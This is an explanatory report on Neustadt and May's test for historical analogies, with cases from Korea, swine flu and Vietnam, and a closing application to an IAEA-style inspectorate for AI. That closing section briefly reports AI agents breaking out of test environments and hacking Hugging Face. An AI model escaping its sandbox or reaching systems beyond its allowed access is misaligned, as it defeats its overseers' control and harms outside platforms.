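# Neustadt and May's "Likenesses and Differences" Test for Historical Analogies

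## What the test is and how it is carried out

The likenesses-and-differences test is a short written exercise for officials who are about to rely on a historical analogy. Someone who draws such an analogy infers that because a present case resembles a past one in some respects, it will or should resemble it in others. The officials first sort what they believe about the present case into three lists, Known, Unclear and Presumed. Then they write down how the past case, the analogue, resembles the present one and how it differs. Richard Neustadt and Ernest May proposed the exercise for American government staff in *Thinking in Time* (1986).

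Neustadt and May were concerned with what happens when someone in a group responds to a new event by recalling an earlier one that looked much the same. That person draws a lesson from the earlier event, such as to stand firm this time or to stay out this time, and the group is soon arguing over how to act before anyone has asked what is going on.

Neustadt (1919–2003) was a political scientist who studied the American presidency, and May (1928–2009) was a historian who taught at Harvard for 55 years. They ran a Harvard course for legislators, ambassadors and mid-career military officers. According to a 1986 review in The New York Review of Books, they found that these students knew surprisingly little history and constantly used historical analogies, usually to support decisions they already thought right. The book that grew out of the course won them the 1988 Grawemeyer Award for Ideas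 Improving World Order, according to getAbstract, a publisher of book summaries. Neustadt and May aimed for small gains, writing that "marginal improvements in performance are worth seeking." They did not expect officials to start reading history books, so they offered "mini-methods", brief procedures that busy staff can carry out on short notice. They most hoped that this test would become standard practice.

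### The steps in order

Before comparing the present situation with the past, staff write down what they believe about it and put each item on one of the three lists. Known is for established facts, Unclear is for open questions, and Presumed is for whatever people treat as true without proof. Donato (2024), in *A Framework for Foresight*, specifies that the lists reflect the decision-maker's standpoint. A staff member who privately doubts one of the president's assumptions must therefore still list it under Presumed.

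Neustadt and May described this step modestly, as "nothing but an injunction to get the facts straight before acting", a line quoted in The Field Grade Leader's *Thinking in Time*, an article for military planners. The step is useful because a group with three lists to fill has to spend some minutes on what the problem is before it debates what to do.

The test separates Presumed from Known because people in a discussion build on both without checking either, which makes the two hard to tell apart. People look for an answer when they can see that a question is open, but not when they have all mistaken a guess for a fact. Presumptions are also where old cases influence people's thinking unnoticed. In *Reasoning from History*, the syllabus for a later version of the Harvard course, May, Neustadt and Zelikow (1996) told students that separating what people take for granted from what they know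 "becomes essential for effective reasoning", and asked them to watch how past events shape the presumptions.

Neustadt and May also sort presumptions into "maybes", "if/then" theories and "truths", according to *7 Ways You Can Use History Without Fucking Up* (2015), a blogger's summary of their book. "The other side will back down" is a maybe. "If we bomb, they will negotiate" is an if/then. A truth is a conviction that its holder will not give up for any evidence, and it is useful to identify these early.

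Neustadt and May had two checks for the items on this list. One is to ask people what odds they would give if they had to bet. The other is "Alexander's question": what new evidence would change this presumption? It is named after Russell Alexander, a member of the committee that advised on the 1976 swine flu vaccination program. An earlier, more demanding version appears in *Reflections*, a chapter of Neustadt's study of that program with the physician Harvey Fineberg. In that version, the group has to say what evidence, on which things, when and why, would make it change the course it now proposes, and to what. A good answer names something observable that someone can be told to watch for. If nobody can name anything, the item is either a truth in the sense above or an unexamined guess.

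Staff turn to the past only at this point, writing down every analogy that anyone raises and any that nobody has put into words. Neustadt and May ranked analogies by their pull. In a passage from page 48 of the book, which the same blogger copied out in *ALLURING_ANALOGS* (2015), the strongest are "irresistible", others are captivating or merely seductive, and some are like the girl or boy next door, so familiar that people grow attached without noticing. Staff write analogies down because of this familiar kind. In 1977, Jimmy Carter's staff believed that a new president can get almost anything done in the first hundred days, and they treated this as a rule of politics. Neustadt and May saw it as an unrecognized historical analogy, which the staff never examined while they set off in a dozen directions at once.

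Each analogue then gets two lists, one of likenesses and one of differences. The Field Grade Leader recommends dividing them under headings such as the immediate locale, the international setting, domestic politics and the military threat. The headings help because an analogy usually comes to mind through one vivid resemblance, and people then tend to look for more of the same kind. A heading such as domestic politics makes them examine an area they otherwise had no reason to consider.

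Long lists can still mislead, since most differences between two events do not matter. The relevant differences are those on which the lesson drawn from the analogue depends. Donato describes staff highlighting the phrases that capture the distinctions. The U.S. Army's *Red Team Handbook*, a manual for officers whose job is to challenge plans, contains a similar tool that adds a column for rating the relevance of every likeness or difference as high, moderate, slight or inconsequential. In its worked example, Iraq as the next Vietnam, the length of the two wars is a likeness of moderate relevance and culture is a difference of high relevance. The handbook then undercuts these ratings by saying that the assessment rests largely on how many criteria the user can cite, when one relevant difference can invalidate an analogy that has ten likenesses.

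After finishing the lists, staff write down why they have to act and what they want to achieve. They ask what has changed and for whom the change is intolerable. Neustadt and May observe that if the earlier situation was tolerable, then "one possible objective is to put it back the way it was" (p. 38). Any other objective should still relate to the factors forcing action, and if it does not, the decision-maker should at least know that. They thought this often goes wrong in ordinary practice, because people who debate what to do without much thought about why can easily settle on an aim that has no clear connection to the problem.

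Staff consider options last, once they have an objective to measure them against. They list the pros and cons of each option, ask how similar moves have worked before, and put Neustadt and May's three questions to it: will it work, will it stick, and if not, what? Neustadt and May also want staff to trace the history of the issue itself, using a timeline and the journalist's questions of who, what, when, where, how and why. They treated this as a separate, smaller method and trusted it more than analogy, and May and colleagues told their students that it was the "better use" of history.

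### Korea, June 1950

On June 25, 1950, North Korea invaded South Korea across the 38th parallel, which divided the two countries. Within a week, President Harry Truman had committed American ground troops. Only months earlier, according to The New York Review of Books, the National Security Council, with Truman presiding, had agreed with the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, that Korea was "of little strategic value" and that using American forces there would be ill-advised.

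Truman acted partly for political reasons. Republicans were accusing him of "losing" China to the Communists, and he feared that Europeans would lose heart if the United States did nothing. But he was also strongly influenced by his memory of Japan's seizure of Manchuria in 1931–32, Italy's attack on Ethiopia in 1935 and Germany's annexation of Austria in 1938. He later wrote that the Communists in Korea were behaving "just as Hitler, Mussolini, and the Japanese had acted". None of his advisers questioned whether the comparison with the 1930s was valid.

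Filled in from the record of that week, from Truman's standpoint, the first three lists would look roughly like this:

| Known | Unclear | Presumed |
|---|---|---|
| North Korean forces have crossed the parallel in strength. | Did Moscow order the attack, approve it, or merely know of it? | The attack is a move by "communism", acting as a single power. |
| The parallel began in 1945 as the line between the American and Soviet occupation zones. | Can the South Korean army hold without American ground troops? | If South Korea falls, communist leaders will go on to attack countries closer to the United States. |
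| The UN Security Council has condemned the attack, with the Soviet delegate absent. | Would China or the Soviet Union send forces, and at what point? | Europeans will lose heart if the United States does not act. |
| The Joint Chiefs have advised against using American forces in Korea. | Is a second attack coming somewhere else? | American troops will prevent a world war, and Soviet forces will stay out of the fighting. |

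The case for going to war rests almost entirely on the presumptions in the right-hand column, which does not make it a bad case. Some of the presumptions were partly sound, since Stalin had approved the North Korean leader's plans that April, but others were not. A Soviet fighter corps entered combat in November 1950 and stayed until the end of the war.

The comparison with the 1930s, under The Field Grade Leader's headings, might run as follows:

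| Heading | Likenesses | Differences |
|---|---|---|
| Locale | A stronger army has entered a weaker neighbor's territory. | Manchuria and Ethiopia fell to foreign powers. In Korea two governments each claim to rule one nation. |
| International setting | A world body exists to resist aggression, and its credit is at stake. | The League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, never reversed the attacks. The UN has called on its members to help South Korea. |
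| Domestic politics | The public remembers a world war and does not want another. | Congress passed neutrality laws in the 1930s. In 1950 the opposition accuses the president of weakness. |
| Military threat | An attack that goes unpunished may invite the next one. | The aggressors of the 1930s were great powers. North Korea is a small state that borders China and the Soviet Union. Washington and Moscow both have the atomic bomb. |

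The first difference is bigger than it looks. Matray (2021), a historian of the war, points out that if Truman had not obtained Soviet consent to divide Korea, it would have come out of the Second World War as one country, probably under a Communist government. So the border that the North violated in 1950 was five years old, and Truman had helped create it. None of the 1930s cases had a similar background.

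Neustadt and May thought that none of this defeated the lesson everyone drew, that aggression has to be resisted. They agreed with Truman's decision to defend South Korea, and the lists support their view, since the UN's backing made resistance easier in 1950 than it had been in 1935. They objected to what came after that decision.

By October the UN forces under General Douglas MacArthur had freed South Korea and pushed the North Koreans back over the parallel. Ellis (2026) notes in *The United States and the Causes of War* that this achieved both the UN mandate and Washington's openly stated aims. Truman then sent MacArthur north with a new objective, to unify Korea under one government. In late November, as the troops neared the Chinese border, China attacked in force and drove them back across the parallel.

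Here the lists might have helped, because even a correct analogy with the 1930s did not support the march north. The League had failed to stop the invasion of Ethiopia and restore what had been there before, but nobody had asked it to conquer Italy. Applied to Korea, the same lesson supports repelling the invasion and restoring the parallel. The page 38 rule points to the same objective, since Washington had found a divided Korea tolerable on June 24. According to The New York Review of Books, Neustadt and May claim that the exercise might have dissuaded Truman from invading the North. At the least, it would have made plain how far he was going beyond anything the League should have done and beyond his own intentions of a few months before. The relevant difference for this second decision was that North Korea was a small state with two large communist neighbors, which mattered far more to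 an advance on the Chinese border than to the defense of the South.

Alexander's question fits the autumn even better than the summer. By then the presumption that mattered was that China would stay out, and evidence against it was easy to name, such as the explicit warnings that Beijing went on to give. *(Mis)interpreting Threats* (2007), an article in *Security Studies*, describes American officials who received increasingly ominous signals and either called the threat a bluff or doubted that it would lead to open military action. Many held to their first conclusion until the Chinese were plainly in the war. If they had written down in September what would change their minds, they would have found it harder to explain away each signal as it arrived, though they might still have done so.

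There are two reasons to treat Neustadt and May's verdict with caution. First, the march north may not have come from a mistake about history. The New York Review of Books attributes it to the exhilaration of success and the chance to show Republicans that Democrats could "roll back" communism. A list drawn up in June would have helped only if someone had consulted it again in late September, when everything seemed to be going well. Second, historians disagree about how much the 1930s mattered. Matray argues that Truman's response to the crisis was entirely consistent with a postwar policy that already treated keeping all of Korea out of Communist hands as important to American security, and that he waited almost a week before committing ground forces. If that is right, the response in June 1950 was less reflexive than Neustadt and May suggest, and there would have been less for the lists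 to correct.

### The May Method

The full exercise requires a staff and at least an hour or two. May also taught a one-page version, now known as the May Method. The Belfer Center's *Applied History Manifesto*, which the political scientist Graham Allison and the historian Niall Ferguson wrote to revive this tradition at Harvard, describes the steps. The user writes the analogy as a headline at the top of a sheet of paper, draws a line down the middle, and fills in one column headed "similar" and another headed "different". The manifesto advises anyone who cannot find at least three entries for each column to consult a historian.

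This version omits the list of presumptions, the statement of the objective, and any way to separate relevant differences from irrelevant ones. The threshold of three measures how much the user knows about the analogue, not whether the analogy is good, which is why the remedy for falling short is to consult a historian. (In Donato's account, the remedy is only further discussion.) Truman's comparison would have passed easily, with four entries on each side in the table above, but passing would not have helped him decide whether to cross the parallel. Still, the test takes little effort and works well as a quick check on people who know only one famous fact about Munich or Pearl Harbor.

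Allison tried the method in 2014, when the centenary of the First World War led many commentators to compare the United States and China with the European powers of 1914. He listed seven similarities and seven differences. He used them to revise his estimate of the risk of war rather than to accept or reject the analogy, concluding that the likelihood of war between the two countries in the decade ahead was "higher than I imagined before examining the analogy—but still unlikely".

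It is sensible to use the sheet to adjust a judgment slightly. But it works on one analogue at a time, and somebody has to choose the analogue. Allison also led a team that searched the last 500 years for cases in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one. They found sixteen, of which twelve ended in war. That is a much higher rate than "unlikely" suggests, even allowing for the fact that the 2014 estimate covered only ten years.

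## Whether the test improves decisions

No one appears to have compared the results of officials who used the test on a real decision with those of similar officials who did not. The evidence is indirect, consisting of Neustadt and May's case histories and other researchers' experiments on how people use analogies. Only a few of those experiments involve writing down likenesses and differences.

### The cases in the book

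Neustadt and May's best example of people handling an analogy well is the Cuban missile crisis. In October 1962 surveillance photographs showed Soviet missiles in Cuba, and most of President John F. Kennedy's advisers at first favored bombing the sites without warning. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general, and George Ball, the undersecretary of state, objected that this would be Pearl Harbor with the roles reversed. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, thought the comparison worthless because Japan had attacked a distant fleet without provocation, whereas the Soviet Union was putting missiles ninety miles from Florida after American warnings. According to *7 Ways You Can Use History Without Fucking Up*, Neustadt and May approved of this argument because it brought out the differences but left intact the essential likeness, the sneak attack. President Kennedy chose a naval blockade.

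This is weak evidence for a written exercise, since Kennedy's advisers argued the analogy out loud and did not follow Neustadt and May's steps. Kennedy also had other reasons to hesitate. The failed Bay of Pigs invasion the year before had made him wary of rushing, and he had several days to think. Even so, he overlooked a basic fact. He remarked that the Soviet move was as if the United States had put missiles in Turkey, which would be dangerous, and McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, had to tell him that it had. Writing out the Known list might have reminded him sooner.

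Swine flu is their example of an analogy that too few people examined. In early 1976 two recruits at Fort Dix, an army training center in New Jersey, fell ill with a virus similar to the one that scientists then blamed for the 1918 influenza pandemic. Blood tests suggested that more than 200 soldiers had caught it, according to Sencer and Millar's *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006). One soldier died. The 1918 pandemic had killed more than half a million Americans, and in March President Gerald Ford announced a program to vaccinate the whole country. Neustadt and Fineberg's *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978) recounts that more than 40 million people received the vaccine, but the disease never reappeared. Officials halted the program after two months. By then, according to History News Network's *Lessons From a Plague That Wasn't*, 500 recipients had reportedly developed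 a paralyzing nerve disease and more than 30 of them had died.

A list of differences drawn up that March could have included at least three. Nobody had found the virus spreading outside Fort Dix. Doctors now had antibiotics for the bacterial pneumonia that killed many of the victims in 1918. Manufacturers could make a vaccine in advance, so the government could store it and wait. Russell Alexander, the committee member behind "Alexander's question", suggested stockpiling, but so mildly that other members barely remembered it when Neustadt and Fineberg interviewed them.

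Sencer, who directed the Centers for Disease Control at the time, and Millar still defended the program thirty years later, arguing that when lives are at stake it is better to overreact than to do too little. Their defense requires only a serious chance that the virus would behave as it did in 1918. If the disease had come back that November, the same three differences would now look like excuses for delay.

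Some of the book's evidence supports a different mini-method, the timeline. A timeline would have been enough, without any analogy, to prevent the 1979 uproar over a Soviet brigade in Cuba. The Carter administration treated the brigade as a new provocation, though the troops had almost certainly been there since 1962. The uproar set the SALT II arms control treaty back by months and took away much of its support in the Senate. The New York Review of Books points out that any of the main participants could have avoided the affair by asking when the troops had arrived.

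*7 Ways* describes surveys in which former students rated another tool, the "placement" of organizations, as the most useful mini-method. Placement means charting an organization's history to understand how it is likely to behave. The CIA, for instance, makes more sense to someone who knows that it began as several separate groups and is only nominally unified. These ratings do not show that the students made better decisions.

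In the preface to *Thinking in Time*, Dean Rusk, who was secretary of state during both the missile crisis and the escalation in Vietnam, objects that Neustadt and May sometimes seemed to begin from their conclusions. The objection has some force, because they knew how every case had ended and could pick out the differences that the ending had made important. They claimed only marginal improvements, and an exercise that takes an hour or two can be worth doing even if it prevents few disasters. But hindsight distorts even this modest claim, because it makes the useful likeness or difference look easier to find than it was.

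### Bundy's memo on France

At the end of June 1965, President Lyndon Johnson was close to deciding to raise American troop strength in Vietnam from 70,000 to over 200,000, according to the Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's internal history of the war (reproduced by Famous Trials). Skeptics pointed to France, which had lost its own war there in 1954. On June 30 Bundy, now Johnson's adviser, sent the president a nine-page memo titled *France in Vietnam, 1954, and the U.S. in Vietnam, 1965*, subtitled "A Useful Analogy?"

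Bundy's comparison of the French and American wars in Vietnam looks much like what Neustadt and May would later recommend. He described the two wars under political and military headings, then compared the two home fronts, using troop numbers and polls. He concluded that despite "superficial similarities" the cases were not fundamentally analogous. In his account, France had been a colonial power fighting Vietnamese nationalism, divided at home and worn down by seven years of war, while the United States was helping a people under Communist attack, at their request. He cited a new poll in which 62 percent of the public approved of Johnson's handling of the crisis, and argued that the United States still had options that France had lost.

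Bundy mentioned several of the superficial similarities in his text but never listed them. He reported frequent changes of government in Saigon, as there had been under the French. He wrote that without American support the country "would quickly succumb to Communist domination". He also cited a poll in which 32 percent of Americans thought they might be in a land war they could not win.

His choice of year mattered more. By 1954 France was on the verge of defeat, so almost any country at the start of a war would have looked different. The New York Review of Books suggests that an analyst would have looked at France in 1950 or 1951, before its heaviest commitment, and asked whether America in 1968 might come to resemble France in 1954. Bundy counted 470,000 men on the French side and 320,000 on the American and South Vietnamese side. The increase that Johnson was considering, and was about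 to make, would bring the second number to about 450,000 and largely remove one of the main differences. Another would disappear if the war lost public support in America, as Vice President Hubert Humphrey had warned Johnson in February that it could. Only the difference over colonialism was sure to last.

The review treats the memo as advocacy, and Bundy's private views support that reading. On the day of the memo, he told Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, that a plan for a large troop increase was "rash to the point of folly", but he included none of that doubt in the comparison with France. Someone who wants to dismiss an analogy can choose a convenient moment in the past and fill in only one column with accurate entries, and the test has no rule against this. A better safeguard would be to have someone who wants the opposite answer fill in the other column.

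### Whether analogies shape decisions at all

If officials use historical analogies only to justify decisions they have already made, examining the analogies will not change those decisions. Yuen Foong Khong, a political scientist, tested this possibility in *Analogies at War* (1992), using records of the 1965 Vietnam decisions and interviews with officials. If analogies served only as justification, they should appear mainly in speeches and should not help explain why officials chose one option over another. Khong found them throughout the private deliberations. He also argued that the analogy with the Korean War in particular explains the form of the intervention. Officials had concluded from Korea that American force could save a southern ally, but also that China might enter the war if they pressed the North too hard. Both lessons fit Johnson's choice of gradual bombing and a limited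 ground war over the heavier options available.

This is encouraging for Neustadt and May because it gives the test something to correct, but Khong also found that officials tended to keep their analogies when colleagues pointed out the flaws. In October 1964 Ball wrote a memo explaining why South Vietnam was not Korea. In Korea the United States had fought under a UN mandate, for a stable government, against an army that had marched across a border. It had none of these advantages in Vietnam. These differences were relevant, but Ball's colleagues read the memo and were not persuaded.

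Alexander George, a political scientist at Stanford, criticized working from one past case at a time. In *Knowledge for Statecraft*, George (1999) credited Neustadt and May with warning officials against relying on a single analogy such as Munich, but objected that they did not say how to draw correct lessons from many cases. He proposed "structured, focused comparison" instead. A researcher takes a recurring problem, such as deterring an attack, asks the same questions about every case, and looks for the conditions under which a strategy worked or failed. An official can then check which of those conditions hold now.

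Bundy's maneuver would be harder under this procedure, because the researcher fixes the questions in advance and cannot base the whole comparison on one convenient year. But such studies take too long to do during a crisis. George worked on his program for thirty years, so a staff can use a study only if the problem has come up often enough to study and someone has already done the work. George thought that this kind of knowledge was better for diagnosing a situation than for prescribing a policy, and that it could not replace the judgment of the people in charge.

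### Experiments

In *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), the psychologist Thomas Gilovich found that irrelevant details can prompt an analogy and change what people recommend. He gave students an invented crisis in which an aggressive country threatened a small democratic neighbor, and asked what the United States should do. In one version, refugees fled in boxcars and officials held their briefing in Winston Churchill Hall. In another, the refugees fled in small boats and the briefing was in Dean Rusk Hall. Students who got the hints of the Second World War recommended a more forceful response than those who got the hints of Vietnam. Yet the two groups gave similar ratings of how closely the crisis resembled each war, so they probably did not notice the hints' influence. The result is a reason to want something like the test, but Gilovich did not ask anyone to list likenesses and differences,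 so the study does not show whether doing so would remove the effect.

Green and Armstrong's *Structured analogies for forecasting* (2007) is the closest thing to a trial of listing. They asked experts to predict how eight real conflicts had ended, disguising the ones that participants might recognize. The conflicts included a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover and a quarrel between two countries over water from a dam. Some experts made predictions unaided, while others first described as many similar conflicts as they could, listed the similarities and differences, and rated each analogue from 0 to 10. Green and Armstrong took the outcome of each expert's highest-rated analogue as that expert's forecast. These forecasts were right 46 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for unaided experts and 28 percent for random guessing.

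The 46 percent figure somewhat overstates the test's benefit, because the final predictions in that condition came from a rule, while Neustadt and May leave the decision to people. Green and Armstrong's 2004 working paper also reports the experts' own predictions after they filled in the form. These were right 42 percent of the time, a smaller gain that chance could more easily explain. In the 22 cases where experts predicted something other than what their own analogues implied, they were right 25 percent of the time, and the rule would have been right 45 percent of the time.

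Green and Armstrong also did not assign experts to the methods at random, and eight conflicts is a small sample. More importantly for judging the test, they had no group that recalled and rated analogues without listing similarities and differences, so the improvement might come from the lists or simply from thinking about past cases.

They also found that experts who thought of at least two analogues made forecasts that were 56 percent accurate, compared with 38 percent for those who thought of one. That fits George's complaint, though people who can recall several cases may simply know more. Experts who discussed the problem with others did no better than those who worked alone, which raises doubts about using the test in groups, as Neustadt and May intended.

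Before 2004 there was almost no evidence on this question. Green and Armstrong searched the literature, wrote to two mailing lists with more than 800 members in total, and found one relevant study. In that 1994 experiment, Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked 123 people to estimate how long a computer assignment would take. Those who first recalled similar tasks were less overoptimistic, especially if they described how the earlier tasks related to this one. Describing that connection is close to what the test requires, but the participants were estimating how long their own assignments would take rather than making policy decisions.

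Green and Armstrong later applied their method to what they called the "global warming alarm movement". The statistician Andrew Gelman (2013), in *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, found the general approach appealing but the execution "disturbingly flawed". The name they gave the case shows the problem, because anyone asked for analogues to an "alarm" will tend to think of other alarms, including false ones, and may never consider slow physical processes that scientists measured correctly. Like Bundy's choice of a convenient year, a convenient label can skew the comparison before anyone has written a list.

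More recent experiments study how analogies affect the audience. In *Learning From Yesterday, Today*, Blair, Lendway and Schwartz (2024) surveyed 4,444 Americans in three experiments about a future crisis and the president's response to it. In one scenario China invaded Taiwan, and for some respondents the president justified a strong military response by recalling Munich. On average, adding an analogy raised the share who thought the president had chosen the best strategy by 7.4 percentage points, and raised favorable views of presidential qualities such as competence and intelligence by 14.2 points. Analogies worked better than an appeal to gut feeling, but the researchers could not distinguish the effect of an analogy from that of citing expert advice. The surveys did not test whether listing likenesses and differences helps, since respondents heard the analogy only from the person using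 it, but they do show why a leader might prefer that nobody list the differences.

Staff can now ask a language model to suggest analogues. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Past Meets Present* and found the models generally promising, although they sometimes invented events or fell back on stereotyped comparisons. Having the model criticize its own suggestions helped. The models were much weaker than today's, and the study tested whether they could find good matches, not whether their suggestions improved anyone's decisions. A model could easily supply the second and third analogues that most of Green and Armstrong's experts lacked, but it could not supply personal experience. The experts' forecasts were 49 percent accurate when based on cases that they or people close to them had lived through, and 37 percent accurate when based on secondhand accounts.

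### Which differences count

The procedure has users list likenesses and differences but not weigh them. Bundy could follow it and still treat a temporary difference as decisive, and Ball's colleagues could still underrate differences that were decisive. The Army's handbook does include a relevance column for recording weights, but users still need some way to arrive at them.

In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963), the philosopher of science Mary Hesse distinguished two kinds of relation. Horizontal relations are the resemblances between one case and the other, which the two lists record. Vertical relations connect the features of a single case to its outcome, usually as causes. An analogy supports a prediction only if the features that the cases share are the ones that produced the outcome in the first case. The psychologist Dedre Gentner reached a similar view by studying how people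 reason. In her "structure-mapping" theory (1983), a good analogy carries over a connected system of relations, especially causal ones, and it matters little whether the objects look alike. An atom can resemble the solar system even though its nucleus is not hot or yellow like the sun. Gilovich's boxcars, by contrast, are a vivid resemblance with no causal role.

Someone filling in the lists has to ask, for each difference, whether the lesson depends on it. To answer, they have to write out the lesson and the reasons it held in the past case, then check whether the difference removes any of those reasons.

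The first entry on the swine flu list is that nobody had found the virus spreading outside Fort Dix. People concluded from 1918 that everyone should be vaccinated before winter. That conclusion depended on the claims that the virus would spread across the country, that it would kill many of the people it infected, and that vaccination would prevent far more harm than it caused. The first entry is a relevant difference because it bears directly on the first claim. If the virus does not spread, vaccination prevents no deaths but still has side effects. The antibiotics matter less because they weaken the second claim without refuting it. Unlike 1918, 1976 was a presidential election year, but that difference has no bearing on what the virus would do.

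A defender of the program could fairly reply that the 1918 pandemic also had a fairly mild first wave in the spring and did most of its killing in the fall, so a quiet March proved little. But this is a stronger reason to manufacture the vaccine at once, since that takes months, than to inject 40 million people before anyone has seen the virus spread. Separating the two steps leads staff to Alexander's stockpile, and to the strongest objection to it, that influenza might spread faster than a vaccination campaign that began only after the first outbreaks. Staff could have spent the summer investigating how fast the virus could travel and how fast clinics could work. They could also have watched for an early warning in the Southern Hemisphere, where the influenza season falls in the middle of the year. The southern winter passed without a swine flu epidemic, but the vaccinations still began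 in October.

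## The test applied to AI and nuclear weapons

The claim that AI is like nuclear weapons is too vague to test, because no lesson follows from it until someone has a decision to make. The decision people often have in mind when they draw the comparison is whether states should create an international inspectorate for advanced AI, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

The IAEA opened in Vienna in 1957. It promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology and sets safety standards, but it is best known for verification, which means checking that parties to an agreement are keeping it. Under the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty of 1968, member countries without nuclear weapons must declare their uranium and plutonium. Inspectors check the declarations by measuring the material, sealing containers and installing cameras. The agency has no force of its own, so it reports cheating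 to the UN Security Council.

In 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and two colleagues proposed an AI body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025). Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, and Graham Allison called for one that year in *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023). So did António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, according to *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024), an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. *Domestic frontier AI regulation an IAEA for AI an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes four institutions, including an "IAEA for AI". In September 2026, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the president of Finland's office posted. The call, which concerns the most advanced models,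 asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, "enable verification", and convene states when models reach certain capabilities.

The current occasion for the analogy is a speech in Barbados on November 23, 2026, in which Guterres urged governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common methods to verify risks, and he named nuclear energy among the technologies that had earned trust because their makers had to answer for them (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). Independent oversight could take the form of an inspectorate.

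### Known, Unclear and Presumed in December 2026

Nobody appears to have published Neustadt and May's first three lists for this decision. The lists below are written from the standpoint of a government that signed the September call and must now decide whether to back an inspectorate. They draw on, among other sources, the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an account of the September UN meetings, and the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), an advisory brief.

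| Known | Source and date |
|---|---|
| Companies build nearly all the leading models. In 2023 they produced 51 notable models and governments produced two. | Klyman and Piliero, September 2024 |
| Anyone can download models about one generation behind the best. | Klyman and Piliero, September 2024 |
| Frontier models depend on compute, the hardware and processing time used to train and run them. | United Nations, June 2025 |
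| AI agents have broken out of their test environments and hacked an outside platform. | Center on International Cooperation, October 2026 |
| The United States and China have a narrow deal on AI incidents. | Center on International Cooperation, October 2026 |
| Neither country was among the first signers of the September call. | President of the Republic of Finland, September 2026 |

| Unclear | Presumed |
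|---|---|
| Can inspectors track chips well enough to detect a hidden training run? | Governments will agree on the danger without a shock like Hiroshima. |
| How fast is the compute needed for a dangerous model falling? | The most dangerous models will keep needing very large training runs. |
| What would Washington and Beijing accept beyond their deal on incidents? | A government that signs can make its companies comply. |
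| How long does it take for downloadable models to match a frontier model's dangerous abilities? | States can set up an agency before they need it. |

The entry on downloadable ("open-weight") models is two years old but still roughly holds. The best of these models now come from China and trail the leading models by some months.

Alexander's question matters most for the presumption about a shock. Some evidence supports the presumption. AI came up in 128 of 194 speeches at the General Assembly in September 2026, compared with five speeches four years earlier. A UN scientific panel had warned in June that AI could "cause catastrophic harm", according to *From AI to 'killer robots'*, by UNRIC, a UN information office. But the American delegate, Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" when the Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks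 of advanced AI. The meeting came two months after agents built by OpenAI had hacked the platform Hugging Face. *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*, by the Arms Control Association, records that a year earlier Kratsios had rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control". The incidents in between had made little difference to the American position.

A government could therefore decide now what it will watch for. It should stop presuming that warnings and minor incidents are enough if Guterres's deadline passes in November 2027 and the United States and China have still not joined talks on any text that provides for verification.

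Hiroshima's role in bringing about international control is also easy to overstate. The shock of the bombing made people take the idea seriously at once, but did not bring agreement on it. The IAEA opened twelve years later, and countries signed the Nonproliferation Treaty eleven years after that.

### Likenesses and differences in print

Several authors have compared AI with nuclear technology at length. In shortened form, their lists are:

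| Authors | Likenesses | Differences |
|---|---|---|
| Kissinger and Allison, 2023 | Two rival powers lead, and both have an interest in preventing catastrophe. | Companies lead the work. AI is digital and hard to count. It moves too fast for long negotiations. |
| Klyman and Piliero, 2024 | Both can cause catastrophe, have peaceful and violent uses, and require finite physical inputs. | AI is general-purpose, decentralized, often openly available and getting cheaper. It has not yet caused mass deaths. |
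| Hatz, 2025, summarizing other scholars | Both began in scientific breakthroughs, could transform society and matter to military strategy. | AI is intangible, develops faster and is harder to monitor. Countries do not agree on its risks. |

Hatz also contrasts private companies' dominance in AI with early state control of nuclear technology, citing Vermeer's 2024 study for RAND, which compared AI with four earlier technologies. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, said in Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026) that an IAEA for AI was unlikely because the technology's spread is hard to control.

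Klyman and Piliero's table in the Bulletin has ten likenesses and ten differences, so it would easily pass the May Method. Many of the entries have no bearing on an inspectorate. One entry, for instance, is that AI "can resemble human intelligence", but inspectors could count the chips in a data center whether or not it does.

These authors do not rate each difference by whether inspection depends on it, so the ratings that follow are this report's own. The lesson to test is that inspectors can help keep a dangerous technology within agreed limits. It held for nuclear weapons, as far as it did, because a bomb needs material that is hard to make and can be measured, because inspectors can usually tell a power program from a bomb program, and because the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb.

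Speed, the third difference on Kissinger and Allison's list, affects when an agency could start more than whether it could work. President Dwight Eisenhower proposed an atomic agency in December 1953, and setting it up took less than four years. That would be slow for AI, but an agency that could revise its own technical rules would not need a new treaty for every new model. AI has not caused mass deaths, which makes agreement less likely but does not make inspection harder.

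### Software and fissile material

Kissinger and Allison argue that arms control became possible where each side could verify what the other was doing, and that verification was easier for nuclear weapons because they are physical objects. They write that AI is "conceptual". An inspector cannot weigh a model, and a developer can copy one onto a drive, so an inspectorate that had to track software would fail.

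The usual reply is to count chips instead. The United Nations brief calls compute one of the most promising points for verification, either by controlling the movement of AI hardware or by building controls into it. Hatz reports a similar argument from Sastry and colleagues, who note that chips are tangible and come from a concentrated supply chain, unlike data and algorithms. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty with a compute threshold above which development would face special requirements. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China limit the size of training runs and verify the limits by tracking chips.

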